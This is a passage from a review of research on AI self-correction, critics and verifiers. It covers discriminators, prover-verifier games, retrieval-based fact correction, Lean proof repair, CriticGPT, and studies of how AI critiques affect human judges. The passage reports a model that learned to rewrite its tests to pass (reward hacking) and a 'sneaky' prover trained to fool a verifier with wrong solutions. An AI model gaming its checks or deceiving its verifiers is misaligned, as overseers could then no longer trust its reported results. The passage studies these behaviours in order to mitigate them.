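| The same with a weaker penalty | 75.6% |
| With replayed examples added | 76.3% |
| With eight votes instead of three | 77.0% |

The safeguards prevented the collapse over this period, but the gain of 3 points is much smaller than the 10 or 11 points from a separate verifier. Part of the difference may be due to the separate verifiers' longer training of 500 steps. IFEval has 541 prompts, so each row differs from the one before by only about four or five prompts, and the ranking of the safeguards by benefit is uncertain. Designers who have a good separate verifier should probably use it.

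### Learning from human answers as well as tests

A generator can also exploit a test someone else wrote. Damani and colleagues guard against this with the same kind of GAN-style discriminator they used for bug fixes, which is trained to distinguish human answers from the model's. In image generation, such a discriminator's score can be used to adjust the generator directly, because small changes to the pixels change the score smoothly. Words can't be changed gradually in this way, so a language model has to be trained by reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's score as the reward.

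If $D$ is the discriminator's estimate that an answer came from a human, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} D & \text{if the answer passes the test} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An answer that looks human but fails the test gets no reward. The discriminator trains only on answers that pass, because its score for a failing answer never affects the reward.

Damani and colleagues tested this on a number puzzle that deliberately left the model a way to cheat. The model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target and return its solution with an unchanged file of tests, but it could rewrite the tests. The example answers came from another model, o4-mini, and 10% of them included rewritten tests. A model trained only to pass the tests learned to cheat almost every time. With the discriminator, cheating fell to 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Early in training with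 the discriminator, cheating rose briefly and then fell, probably because it had become common enough for the discriminator to recognise it as a sign that the model wrote the answer. This protection depends on the examples, and would presumably fail if most of them included rewritten tests.

Multiplying the two signals worked better on this task than adding them. Suppose a cheating answer passes the test, but the discriminator is certain that it came from the model, so $D$ is 0. The product is then 0, while the sum is still 1, which is more than any failed but honest attempt can earn.

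The discriminator can also rely on the wrong features. When the model wrote short stories, a discriminator that read the full text relied heavily on length, and the length of the stories fluctuated as the generator adapted to the discriminator. Giving the discriminator a summary of each story's plot, style and tone made training steadier. The share of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the model's story to a human's rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's preference alone raised this share slightly more, but over half of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. Damani and colleagues say that careful engineering reduced but did not eliminate the instability of adversarial training.

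### Prover-verifier games

In an earlier experiment, described in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a generator to write wrong answers on purpose, so that the discriminator would always have difficult examples. They wanted solutions that people can check easily. They had found that when they rewarded a model only for right answers to grade-school mathematics problems, its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers stayed right.

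In this game, a large model called the prover is told to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", and a much smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether the prover's solutions are correct. The prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions if it is helpful and wrong ones if it is sneaky. Asked about February 1900, a sneaky prover might well offer the false rule that century years need only be divisible by 100 to be leap years.

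In each round, a new verifier first learns from solutions by the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with correct and incorrect ones in equal numbers. A new prover then trains against it. The ideal outcome has two properties:

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover always writes correct solutions, and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write.

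Neural networks can only approximate these, but the verifiers did become harder to fool. Over successive rounds, new sneaky provers needed more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

Kirchner and colleagues then gave solutions to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each one was correct. As the rounds went on, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were right considerably more often than the original model's and as easy to check, but no easier. The game therefore prevented the usual loss of clarity. The sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to judge, although this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

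The helpful prover's solutions were clearer but less accurate than those of a model trained only for right answers, a trade-off that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, a follow-up from 2026, proposes to avoid this tax by splitting the prover into two models. One trains only to find right answers. The other, a "translator", then learns to rewrite the first model's solutions in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answers.

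The game worked when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computation used to train the prover. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust and the solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, although poorly chosen training settings could also explain the result.

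The choice of reward mattered here too, but in a different way from Damani and colleagues' experiment. Training went worse when the reward counted the verifier's score only if the prover had written a correct or incorrect solution as instructed. Kirchner and colleagues think this happened because the two kinds of prover quickly adopted different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics. Their preferred reward prioritises convincing the verifier and penalises any solution the verifier rates below average.

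### Corrections as training data

A corrected answer can become a training example, so that the generator gives the better answer the first time. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used this to make an assistant less harmful without human labels of harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. The model then criticised its reply according to one of 16 written principles and revised it, repeating this until it had four revisions. With 182,831 prompts, this produced more than 700,000 revised replies.

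Each training example contained the original prompt and a revised reply, but not the first reply or the critique. Bai and colleagues trained a fresh model on these examples, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. It was less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than a model trained on human judgments of harm. They then used reinforcement learning, with an AI judging which reply was less harmful, to produce assistants that were less harmful than all three.

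The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the first replies. For large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference. The flawed critiques probably did little damage because even an exaggerated objection to a harmful reply pushes the revision in a safer direction, whereas a false objection to a proof may lead the corrector to change a correct step. As the revisions' harmlessness scores rose, their helpfulness scores fell.

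The critique can be useful training data too. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gaining Wisdom from Setbacks*, trained Alpaca-7B, an early open model, on its own explanations of why certain answers were harmful, along with examples of good answers. The share of harmless replies rose from 52.5% to 72.4%, compared with 63.0% after training on good answers alone and at most 62.6% after training on critiques and revisions. Some of the advantage may come from the method's prompt, which also reminds the model to be harmless when it answers.

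These methods teach a model to imitate existing corrections, so it also learns any mistakes in them. Practising corrections for a reward, as Wu and Raghunathan's generator did, reduces this risk but needs problems with known answers. Harmful replies have no such answers, so Bai and colleagues had to rely on the model's own revisions.

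## What do documents, tests and proof checkers add?

For factual answers, programs and proofs, a discriminator can compare the answer with something the generator did not write. Bai and colleagues had no such outside reference when they had a model revise harmful replies. With the Naval Observatory's page in its prompt, a discriminator that never learned the leap-year exception for century years only has to detect that the page and the answer disagree. The review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that a second pass is only as useful as the information it has that the first pass lacked.

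### Searching the web after answering

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system that checks text from any language model against the web. A model writes questions about each part of the text, and the system searches Google for each question and keeps the most relevant passage. The model then decides whether the passage and the text imply different answers to the question, and edits the text only if they do. In one example from the model's prompt, a text says that the nose switches between nostrils every 45 minutes during sleep. The search finds an article that gives about two hours, and the edit changes only the time.

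Human judges scored the share of sentences that the retrieved passages fully supported, and whether the revision kept the text's original intent. The table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor that had learned from Wikipedia passages:

| Text | Supported before | After RARR | After EFEC | Intent kept by RARR | Intent kept by EFEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 35.4% | 43.4% | 48.3% | 90.0% | 16.0% |
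| Chains of reasoning | 24.5% | 31.5% | 51.7% | 92.6% | 6.0% |
| Replies in a dialogue | 13.2% | 28.3% | 48.7% | 95.6% | 39.7% |

EFEC often cut a passage down to one sentence, which is easier to support but gives the reader less information. RARR kept nearly everything, including many claims for which it had found no support. When Gao and colleagues edited 30 of the factual answers by hand until every sentence had support, they preserved 88% of the text, so RARR could have fixed much more while keeping most of the text.

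RARR also edited claims in isolation. One text argued that Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and therefore needs only one hand to count to five. RARR found that he has four and corrected the number but left the conclusion unchanged.

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, let the model choose its own searches and revise its answer up to three times. They also ran the same prompts without the search engine, which shows how much the search itself adds. These are ChatGPT's results on three sets of factual questions:

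| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 51.8% | 72.9% | 32.7% |
| Revised without search | 55.2% | 73.5% | 33.1% |
| Revised with search | 62.0% | 75.1% | 40.3% |
| Searching before answering (ReAct) | 52.0% | 63.7% | 39.1% |

Most of the gain came from the search. Kamoi and colleagues object that a model that searches before it answers might do as well as one that searches to correct itself. In the last row, the model that searched first did worse, but it used ReAct, an early method, and searching first did better in a later comparison.

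Li and Flanigan (2024), in *RAC*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo search results before it wrote biographies, and then applied both older correctors. The scores measure how many of the claims agree with the person's Wikipedia article:

| | Written without search | Written with search |
|---|---|---|
| Original biography | 78.9 | 93.4 |
| After RARR | 79.6 | 85.5 |
| After CRITIC | 85.2 | 92.0 |

Searching before writing worked better than either correction method, and correcting the better biographies made them worse. The break-even problem therefore applies to individual claims as well as to whole answers. Designers should probably let the model search before it answers when they can, and use correction for the errors that remain.

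RAC, Li and Flanigan's own method, is more selective. For answers written with search, it splits the text into atomic claims, uses its documents to label each one True, False or Not Mentioned, and corrects only the false ones. It keeps the Not Mentioned claims because deleting them gave worse results in preliminary tests. RAC searches once per answer, while RARR searches once for every question about every sentence.

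### How FactCorrector decides which claims are false

Retrieved passages can disagree with each other. FactCorrector, the system for long answers from January 2026, weighs them against each other in the following steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims and replaces pronouns with names, so that "it had 29 days" becomes "February 1900 had 29 days".
2. For each claim, the model writes a search query. The system keeps the top three Google results, with up to 4,000 characters of text from each page.
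3. A model judges whether each passage supports a claim, contradicts it or has no bearing on it, and gives a probability for that judgment. It compares the passages with each other in the same way.
4. The system combines these judgments into a probability that each claim is true.
5. The corrector receives the claims with a probability below 50%, along with the passages linked to them. It also receives the claims at exactly 50%, which usually means that the search found nothing relevant, and leaves these out of the new version.
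6. The system assesses the revision in the same way and keeps it only if factual precision, the share of supported claims, has risen.

The fourth step treats every claim and every passage as a variable that is either true or false. If $x$ is one combination of values for all of them, its probability is

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{j} f_j(x)$$

where each factor $f_j$ expresses one piece of information and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Some factors describe how far to trust a claim or passage at the start. A claim starts at 0.5, and a passage from a reliable source starts at 0.99. Other factors describe the links, and they lower the weight of any combination that violates one, such as a passage and a claim that contradict each other both being true. The probability of a claim is the sum over all combinations in which it is true.

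For example, take the claim that February 1900 had 29 days, and suppose that a combination gets a factor of 0.1 if it violates a link and 0.9 if it does not. If the only passage is the Naval Observatory's, which contradicts the claim, the weights for the claim being true and false are

$$0.5\,(0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 0.9) = 0.054, \qquad 0.5\,(0.99 \times 0.9 + 0.01 \times 0.9) = 0.45$$

so the claim's probability is 0.054/0.504, or about 11%. Now suppose the search also finds a calendar that someone made with Excel, which supports the claim. Ignoring the link between the two passages, the results are:

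| Passages found | Probability that the claim is true | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Observatory (trust 0.99) | 11% | False |
| Observatory (0.99) and Excel calendar (0.6) | 20% | False |
| Observatory (0.99) and Excel calendar (0.99) | 50% | Unverified |
| Excel calendar only (0.99) | 89% | True |

The calculation handles disagreement sensibly, but the label depends on which pages the search returns and how much the designer trusts them.

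The method also takes a lot of computation. An answer with seven claims and three passages for each would need up to 147 comparisons between claims and passages in every round. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also trained a small model to write corrections in a single call. It improved precision too, but by less than the full system did with any of the four models they used.

### FactCorrector's results

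Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the system on 200 answers from their VELI5 dataset, which comes from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About half of the dataset's answers are the forum's most popular replies, and the other half are deliberately wrong answers from a language model. One of the rival methods simply asked the model to correct the answer from memory, with no documents. The table shows average factual precision:

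| Model | Before | Corrected from memory | RAC | FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 95% | 91% | 97% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 70% | 91% | 86% | 93% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 74% | 94% | 88% | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62% | 72% | 85% | 84% |

FactCorrector raised precision by 21 points on average and correction from memory raised it by 17, so the documents added only about 4 points on this dataset. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest this is because the models had seen similar Reddit posts in training. The documents helped much more on a set of biographies, which contain more obscure facts. There, FactCorrector improved precision with all four models, while correction from memory lowered it with two of them.

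The same assessor, FactReasoner, finds the errors, decides whether to keep each revision and produces the scores in the table. CyberCorrect's "overshoot rate" had the same weakness. If FactReasoner mistakes a true claim for a false one, FactCorrector will change the claim, and the change will count as an improvement. The rival methods don't use FactReasoner before it scores them. The scores also depend on which model runs FactReasoner. In the "before" column, four models assessed the same 200 answers, but their estimates range from 62% to 78%.

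Another test used answers to history questions whose average precision was already typically above 89%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report the results as relative gain, which is the change in precision divided by the average of the old and new values. FactCorrector's relative gains were between 0 and 0.04. It was unlikely to score below zero because it discards any revision that the assessor rates no better than the original. Correction from memory does not include this check, and its relative gain with GPT-OSS-120B was −0.49.

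The most direct test of harm used 100 true claims that needed no correction. Each came with one passage that supported it and one false passage that contradicted it. Another model then judged whether the "corrected" claim still meant the same as the original:

| Model | Unchanged in meaning after FactCorrector | After RAC | After correction from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 87% | 87% | 30% |
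| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 77% | 17% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 78% | 73% | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66% | 89% | 37% |
| Granite 4.0 Tiny | 97% | 84% | 40% |

With Llama, FactCorrector changed the meaning of 40 of the 100 true claims. A change of meaning is not always an error, since a model may add further true information. But the rule that precision must rise does not protect a true claim if the false passage has misled the assessor, because the assessor then counts changing the claim as an improvement.

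Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also had people examine the corrections of 30 VELI5 answers, which contained an average of 2.3 incorrect claims and 4.4 correct ones:

| Incorrect claims | Share | Correct claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 67.4% | Preserved | 60.9% |
| Not fixed, or not fully | 26.4% | Partly preserved | 9.2% |
| Corrected more than necessary | 3.3% | Lost | 27.7% |
| Not a valid claim | 2.9% | Not a valid claim | 2.3% |

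On these averages, the system fixed about 1.6 errors per answer and lost about 1.2 true claims. The 21-point rise in precision looks far more impressive because precision does not measure how many true claims were lost. The percentages are rough, since there were only 30 answers and they differed widely. Still, they show why *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* recommends that evaluators report both the newly supported claims and how much of the original's supported content was kept.

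Some of the loss probably comes from removing claims the system cannot verify. A claim may lack evidence because it is too obvious for anyone to write down. Gao and colleagues give the example "Video games require electricity", for which a search tends to return pages on related but different subjects. RARR and RAC keep such claims, but they also keep invented ones. Which policy is better depends on whether a false statement or a missing true one would harm the reader more.

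### Checking the facts in a rebuttal

A rebuttal can itself contain errors. *Generating Grounded Responses to Counter Misinformation via Learning Efficient Fine-Grained Critiques* (Xu, Zhang and Deng, 2025) presents MisMitiFact, a system that writes and then corrects replies to false claims. A language model drafts a reply from the claim and some evidence. Three small critics check the draft's numbers, its names and whether it stays on topic, and the language model then revises the draft.

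In one example, an Australian politician claimed that 122,000 people were sleeping rough and that 80% of them were women. According to the evidence, about 122,000 people were homeless but only 7,636 were sleeping rough, and men made up 57% of homeless people and 66% of those sleeping rough. The draft corrected the main error but gave 66% as the share of men among all homeless people. The number critic corrected this to 57%. Checking only that the number appeared somewhere in the evidence would have missed the mistake, because 66% did appear there.

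Xu and colleagues trained the critics without any human-written critiques. They took explanations from published fact-checks and swapped a number or name for another from the same evidence. Because they knew what they had swapped, they could fill in a critique template automatically. For the topic critic, they had another model write explanations that went off topic.

They compared MisMitiFact with MisinfoCorrect, an earlier system that writes a reply without critics, and with Self-Refine. GPT-4o-mini judged replies to 100 claims from each dataset on accuracy and on how well they refuted the claim, on a scale from 0 to 1:

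| Generator and dataset | MisinfoCorrect without evidence | MisinfoCorrect with evidence | Self-Refine with evidence | MisMitiFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, public health | 0.683 | 0.844 | 0.784 | 0.838 |
| Llama 2, public health | 0.605 | 0.813 | 0.827 | 0.810 |
| Vicuna, COVID-19 vaccines | 0.742 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.840 |
| Llama 2, COVID-19 vaccines | 0.649 | 0.751 | 0.806 | 0.804 |

Giving MisinfoCorrect the evidence raised its score by 0.09 to 0.21. MisMitiFact, which adds critics, did clearly better than that version of MisinfoCorrect in only one of the four cases. Its main advantage is speed, since its critics produced 5.6 times as many critiques per second as Self-Refine's larger model. These scores do not measure whether the replies change anyone's mind.

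### When the sources are wrong

MisMitiFact used evidence that people had already chosen. For the public health claims, journalists had selected it from credible sources, and for the vaccine claims, Xu and colleagues used a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They leave unreliable evidence to future work, but a system that searches the open web has to deal with it.

Gao and colleagues avoid calling RARR a fact-checker, because a claim can match its source and still be false. A source can also be accurate but irrelevant. One text correctly said that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* had aired on NBC from 1988. RARR found a page promoting reruns of the series on MeTV and replaced NBC with MeTV.

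The wording of the search also matters. Gao and colleagues searched for the sentence "Georgia is called the Peach State, but California actually produces the most peaches" and found an article that supported it. When they searched instead for which state produces the most peaches, they found a newer article that named South Carolina. A neutral question is safer because a query that states the claim tends to return pages that repeat it.

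*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) notes that many correction systems rely on a single retrieval channel and so inherit its biases and gaps. Adding channels helps only if they are independent. Ten websites that copied their dates from the same spreadsheet are no better evidence about February 1900 than one of them would be. A designer can also restrict the search to trusted sources, which avoids many bad pages but leaves more claims without evidence.

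### What a failed test tells the corrector

When the output is a program, the corrector can get new information by running it. Suppose a model writes a function that returns 29 days for February whenever the year is divisible by 4. A test might run it on 1900 and compare the result with the right answer, 28. The failed test shows that the function is wrong for 1900, but it doesn't show the rule for century years. A corrector could pass the test by adding a special case for 1900, and the function would still be wrong for 1800.

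A program can also fail before it returns anything. CRITIC then passes the error message to the model, for example that the name "num_pizza" is not defined. This message is easy to act on because it identifies the faulty name. If the program runs, CRITIC passes on the result without any indication of whether it is right.

Running the code added less than searching the web did. ChatGPT's first programs solved 72.5% of the mathematics problems in GSM8K. After revision, they solved 77.0% if the model had not seen the interpreter's output and 78.2% if it had. On TabMWP, a set of problems about tables, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.0% without the output and 89.0% with it. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model reviewing its own program. The output may have added little because a program that misreads a word problem usually runs without an error and returns a plausible number.

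Tests with known right answers would catch many of these mistakes, but only for the cases they cover. The faulty leap-year function gives the right result for 1999, 2000 and 2004, so it would pass a set of tests with just those years. The year 2000 is a poor test of the rule that century years are not leap years because it is one of the exceptions. If the same model writes both the function and the tests, the tests will probably miss the same cases as the function.

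### What a proof checker tells the corrector

A proof checker doesn't depend on a choice of test cases. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a proof is a kind of program, and the compiler accepts it only if every step follows. The compiler rejects wrong proofs, even convincing ones, and returns messages that identify where they failed.

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, trained a model with 32 billion parameters to use these messages. The model writes a complete proof, receives Lean's errors if the proof fails, and revises it up to twice. In the reinforcement-learning stage, half of the training inputs asked for a new proof and half for the correction of a failed one. They tested it on high-school competition problems (MiniF2F) and on harder problems from the Putnam competition, with 32 attempts at each problem:

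| Benchmark | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F (244 problems) | 88.1% | 90.4% |
| PutnamBench (644 problems) | 43 solved | 57 solved |

As before, revision should be compared with extra fresh attempts. On MiniF2F, 64 attempts without revision reached 89.8% and 128 reached 90.5%. Revising 32 attempts worked about as well as making 128 without revision, although the length limit for each attempt rose by only a third. With a still higher limit and up to five revisions, 32 attempts reached 92.7%, slightly above the 92.2% that the model achieved with 8,192 attempts and no revision. Removing the error messages while still letting the model revise lowered the results significantly, so part of the gain comes from the messages.

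Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, studied which messages help. Just three kinds of message accounted for more than half of one model's errors on MiniF2F, so a corrector sees the same few kinds again and again and can learn how to respond to each. But some are much easier to act on than others. The table shows how often an improved version of the Lin model fixed four kinds of error on its hardest MiniF2F problems:

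| Lean's message | What it means | Share of errors | Fixed by a revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved goals | The proof ends with something left to prove | 23.8% | 0.34% |
| Linarith failed | An automatic tool for linear inequalities could not establish a step | 19.8% | 0.07% |
| Unknown identifier | The proof uses a name that Lean does not recognise | 1.9% | 1.38% |
| Failed to synthesize | Lean cannot find a property or structure that a step needs | 1.3% | 4.04% |

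The most common errors were among the hardest to fix. A small edit may repair an unknown name, but when the tool for inequalities fails, the step may be false, or it may be true but need a fact that the proof has not yet established. The error message does not distinguish these cases, and the corrector may have to find a different argument. Even clear feedback therefore leaves much of the mathematics to the corrector. Many models also fail to follow even simple repair instructions, as the experiments with exact word counts showed.

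Li and colleagues derive a simple condition for when revising is worthwhile. If $P_{\text{refine}}$ is the chance of repairing a failed proof and $P_{\text{direct}}$ the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds, revision is the better use of an attempt when

$$P_{\text{refine}} > P_{\text{direct}}$$

Their results fit this condition. On problems of medium difficulty, fresh attempts solved 77% and repeated revision solved 62%. On the 38 hardest problems, fresh attempts solved four and repeated revision solved five. A search that chose at each step between starting again and revising an earlier attempt solved ten.

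The choice mattered more on PutnamBench. With 256 attempts per problem, the original Lin model solved 41 problems using fresh attempts alone, while the version trained to revise and search in this way solved 110. Training the original on additional complete proofs, without any corrections, raised its total only to 44. These models are small by current standards, and a larger system, Aleph, had already solved 668 problems on a slightly extended version of the benchmark.

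### Proofs of the wrong statement

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement matches the question someone asked. Suppose a person or model translates the February question into Lean and defines a leap year as any year divisible by 4. Lean will accept a proof that 1900 was a leap year and report no error, because every step follows validly from the incorrect definition.

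Such mistranslations are common. Lin and colleagues had people check a sample of unsolved problems from an earlier collection of Lean statements, and more than 80% were mistranslated. The rate for the whole collection is probably lower, because a mistranslated problem is often false and therefore more likely to remain unsolved. A corrector can spend many rounds trying to repair a proof of such a false statement. A mistranslation can also make a problem too easy, so that the system reports success without solving the intended one. Similarly, Aletheia, working in ordinary prose, proved readings of problems that Erdős did not intend.

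Lin and colleagues trained a translator that succeeded on 228 of 300 competition problems, compared with 161 for an earlier one. During training, they used Lean to check that each formal statement was well formed and a language model to judge whether it had the right meaning. Checking the meaning therefore still depends on a fallible model, although checking the proof does not. For an important theorem, a person who understands the question should read the formal statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than checking the proof.

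## Do corrections help the people who read them?

Even with a proof checker, a person must judge whether the formal statement matches the question. Most other answers require people to judge much more, and a model's correction can help or mislead them. Some of these readers are deciding what to believe, while others are trainers whom developers pay to grade a model's answers as part of its training. Recovery and harm rates apply to both groups, because a correction can move a reader from a wrong judgement to a right one or the reverse.

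### Critiques for people who grade summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the task was to summarise the setting of a story about a quiet king. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

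Paid labellers then listed as many faults as they could in summaries of texts they had not seen before. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The critiques led labellers to list about 50% more faults in only slightly more time. With critiques, labellers criticised 78% of the model's summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating of these summaries was 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

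These figures don't show that the labellers became more accurate, since someone who believes a false critique also lists an extra fault and lowers the rating. Saunders and colleagues therefore had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to notice. The same people later judged the faults that other labellers had listed:

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate flaw found | 27% | 45% |
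| Listed faults that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid faults listed per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The critiques helped labellers find real flaws, and the share of listed faults that were valid hardly changed. But labellers listed more faults overall, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Because every summary in this test had a flaw, the results do not show how often a critique convinces a labeller that a good summary is flawed.

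### Errors a model can detect but not explain

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two answers to a question and choosing between them in two ways. One way was to keep the answer that the model, acting as a discriminator, rated higher. The other was to have the model criticise both answers, ask a person how serious each valid criticism was, and keep the answer with the less serious fault. If $q_D$ is the average quality of the answers chosen by the discriminator's rating and $q_C$ that of the answers chosen by critique, then

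$$\text{discrimination–critique gap} = q_D - q_C$$

A positive gap means the model's ratings contain information that its critiques leave out. The gap was positive for summaries and did not shrink as models grew more capable. It was also positive for a type of logic puzzle, but negative for six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions.

The gap between the faults a model can detect and those it can explain matters because a reader can check a critique but not a rating. If a discriminator gives the answer "February 1900 had 29 days" a score of 0.08, the reader can only trust the score or ignore it. If a critique mentions the leap-year exception for century years, the reader can look it up. A trainer who sees only the faults a critic can explain will reward some answers with faults it can't explain, and the generator may learn to produce more of those faults.

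Some of the gap may not come from hidden knowledge of errors. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a discriminator might recognise a labeller's writing style and guess that this labeller's summaries tend to be faulty. Such a rating can be right more often than chance, but it doesn't identify a fault for the reader to check.

### Training a critic on inserted bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code for trainers. Contractors added a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had found it in a review. They also tried to make sure that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the code. Since they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had found it. A reward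 model learned to predict the rankings, and CriticGPT learned through reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

For comparison, other contractors reviewed the code themselves. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than they did. It had an advantage because it had trained on bugs of the same kind, but ordinary ChatGPT also caught many more than the contractors. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and partly to their unfamiliarity with some of the software libraries. They also think some programmers could beat both models.

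The models invented more bugs than people did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include a false or trivial complaint. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ is a setting. Raising $\lambda$ produces longer critiques that catch more bugs and invent more. Nobody knows which setting gives the best training data, because finding out would mean training a separate model for each one.

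In a further test, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added any. On bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, the results were:

| Reviewer | Thoroughness | Invented or trivial problems |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

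The person therefore helped by removing false complaints, not by finding more bugs. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that other trainers preferred critiques written jointly by a person and the model to those written by unassisted people more than 60% of the time.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a trainer had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, another contractor read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated answers rated flawless without seeing a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%. The comparison exaggerates the benefit to the reader, because the 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT singled out. Some contractors may also have believed a false critique.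 OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make mistakes after reading about problems that do not exist.

### Convincing explanations of the wrong answer

Trainers have time to check a critique and are paid to do so, unlike most people who look something up. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. Each judged 20 claims, half of them false, from a collection written to fool people. One group saw only the claims. Three other groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages, GPT-3.5's explanation of why the claim was true or false, or both. A fifth group saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

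People judged 59% of the claims correctly with no help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. The explanation was also much faster to use, at 1.0 minutes per claim instead of 2.5. But GPT-3.5 was wrong about 22% of the claims, and the averages hide what happened then:

| What people saw | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
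| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People were less accurate with a wrong explanation than with no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and many wrote that they had trusted the explanation because it sounded convincing or because they knew nothing about the subject.

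Whether explanations are better than passages depends on how often the model is right. If it is right about a share $p$ of the claims, the table implies that explanations lead to more correct judgements when

$$0.87p + 0.35(1-p) > 0.79p + 0.54(1-p)$$

which holds when $p$ is above about 70%. At 95%, people would judge about 84% of claims correctly with explanations and 78% with passages. Current models are far more accurate than GPT-3.5, which favours explanations. But the rates in the table would probably change too, since people may check a more reliable model less often and its remaining errors may be harder to notice.

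### AI fact checks of news headlines

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested fact checks on 2,159 Americans. All saw the same 40 political headlines, half true and half false. Some saw no fact checks, some saw fact checks by ChatGPT, and some saw fact checks by people. In one part of the experiment, participants said whether they believed each headline, and in another they said whether they would share it.

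The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Human fact checks raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's lowered it by 4.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Its effect on belief depended on its verdict:

| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | Not reliable |
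| True | Unsure | 13 | Not reliable |
| True | False | 4 | −12.8 points |
| False | False | 18 | Not reliable |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.1 points |

ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines, but this did not reliably reduce people's belief in them. The verdicts that did change people's beliefs made them less accurate. An "unsure" verdict appears to influence belief, although the evidence comes from only two headlines. Some readers may take it to mean that the headline could well be true.

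The human fact checks helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines. ChatGPT confirmed only three of those, so its fact checks may have failed to help because of their verdicts, not because of people's attitude towards AI. Participants also knew when a fact check came from ChatGPT, while those who saw human fact checks did not learn who had written them. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the source from that of the content. A current model that searches the web would presumably confirm many more true headlines.

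### Rebuttals in conversation

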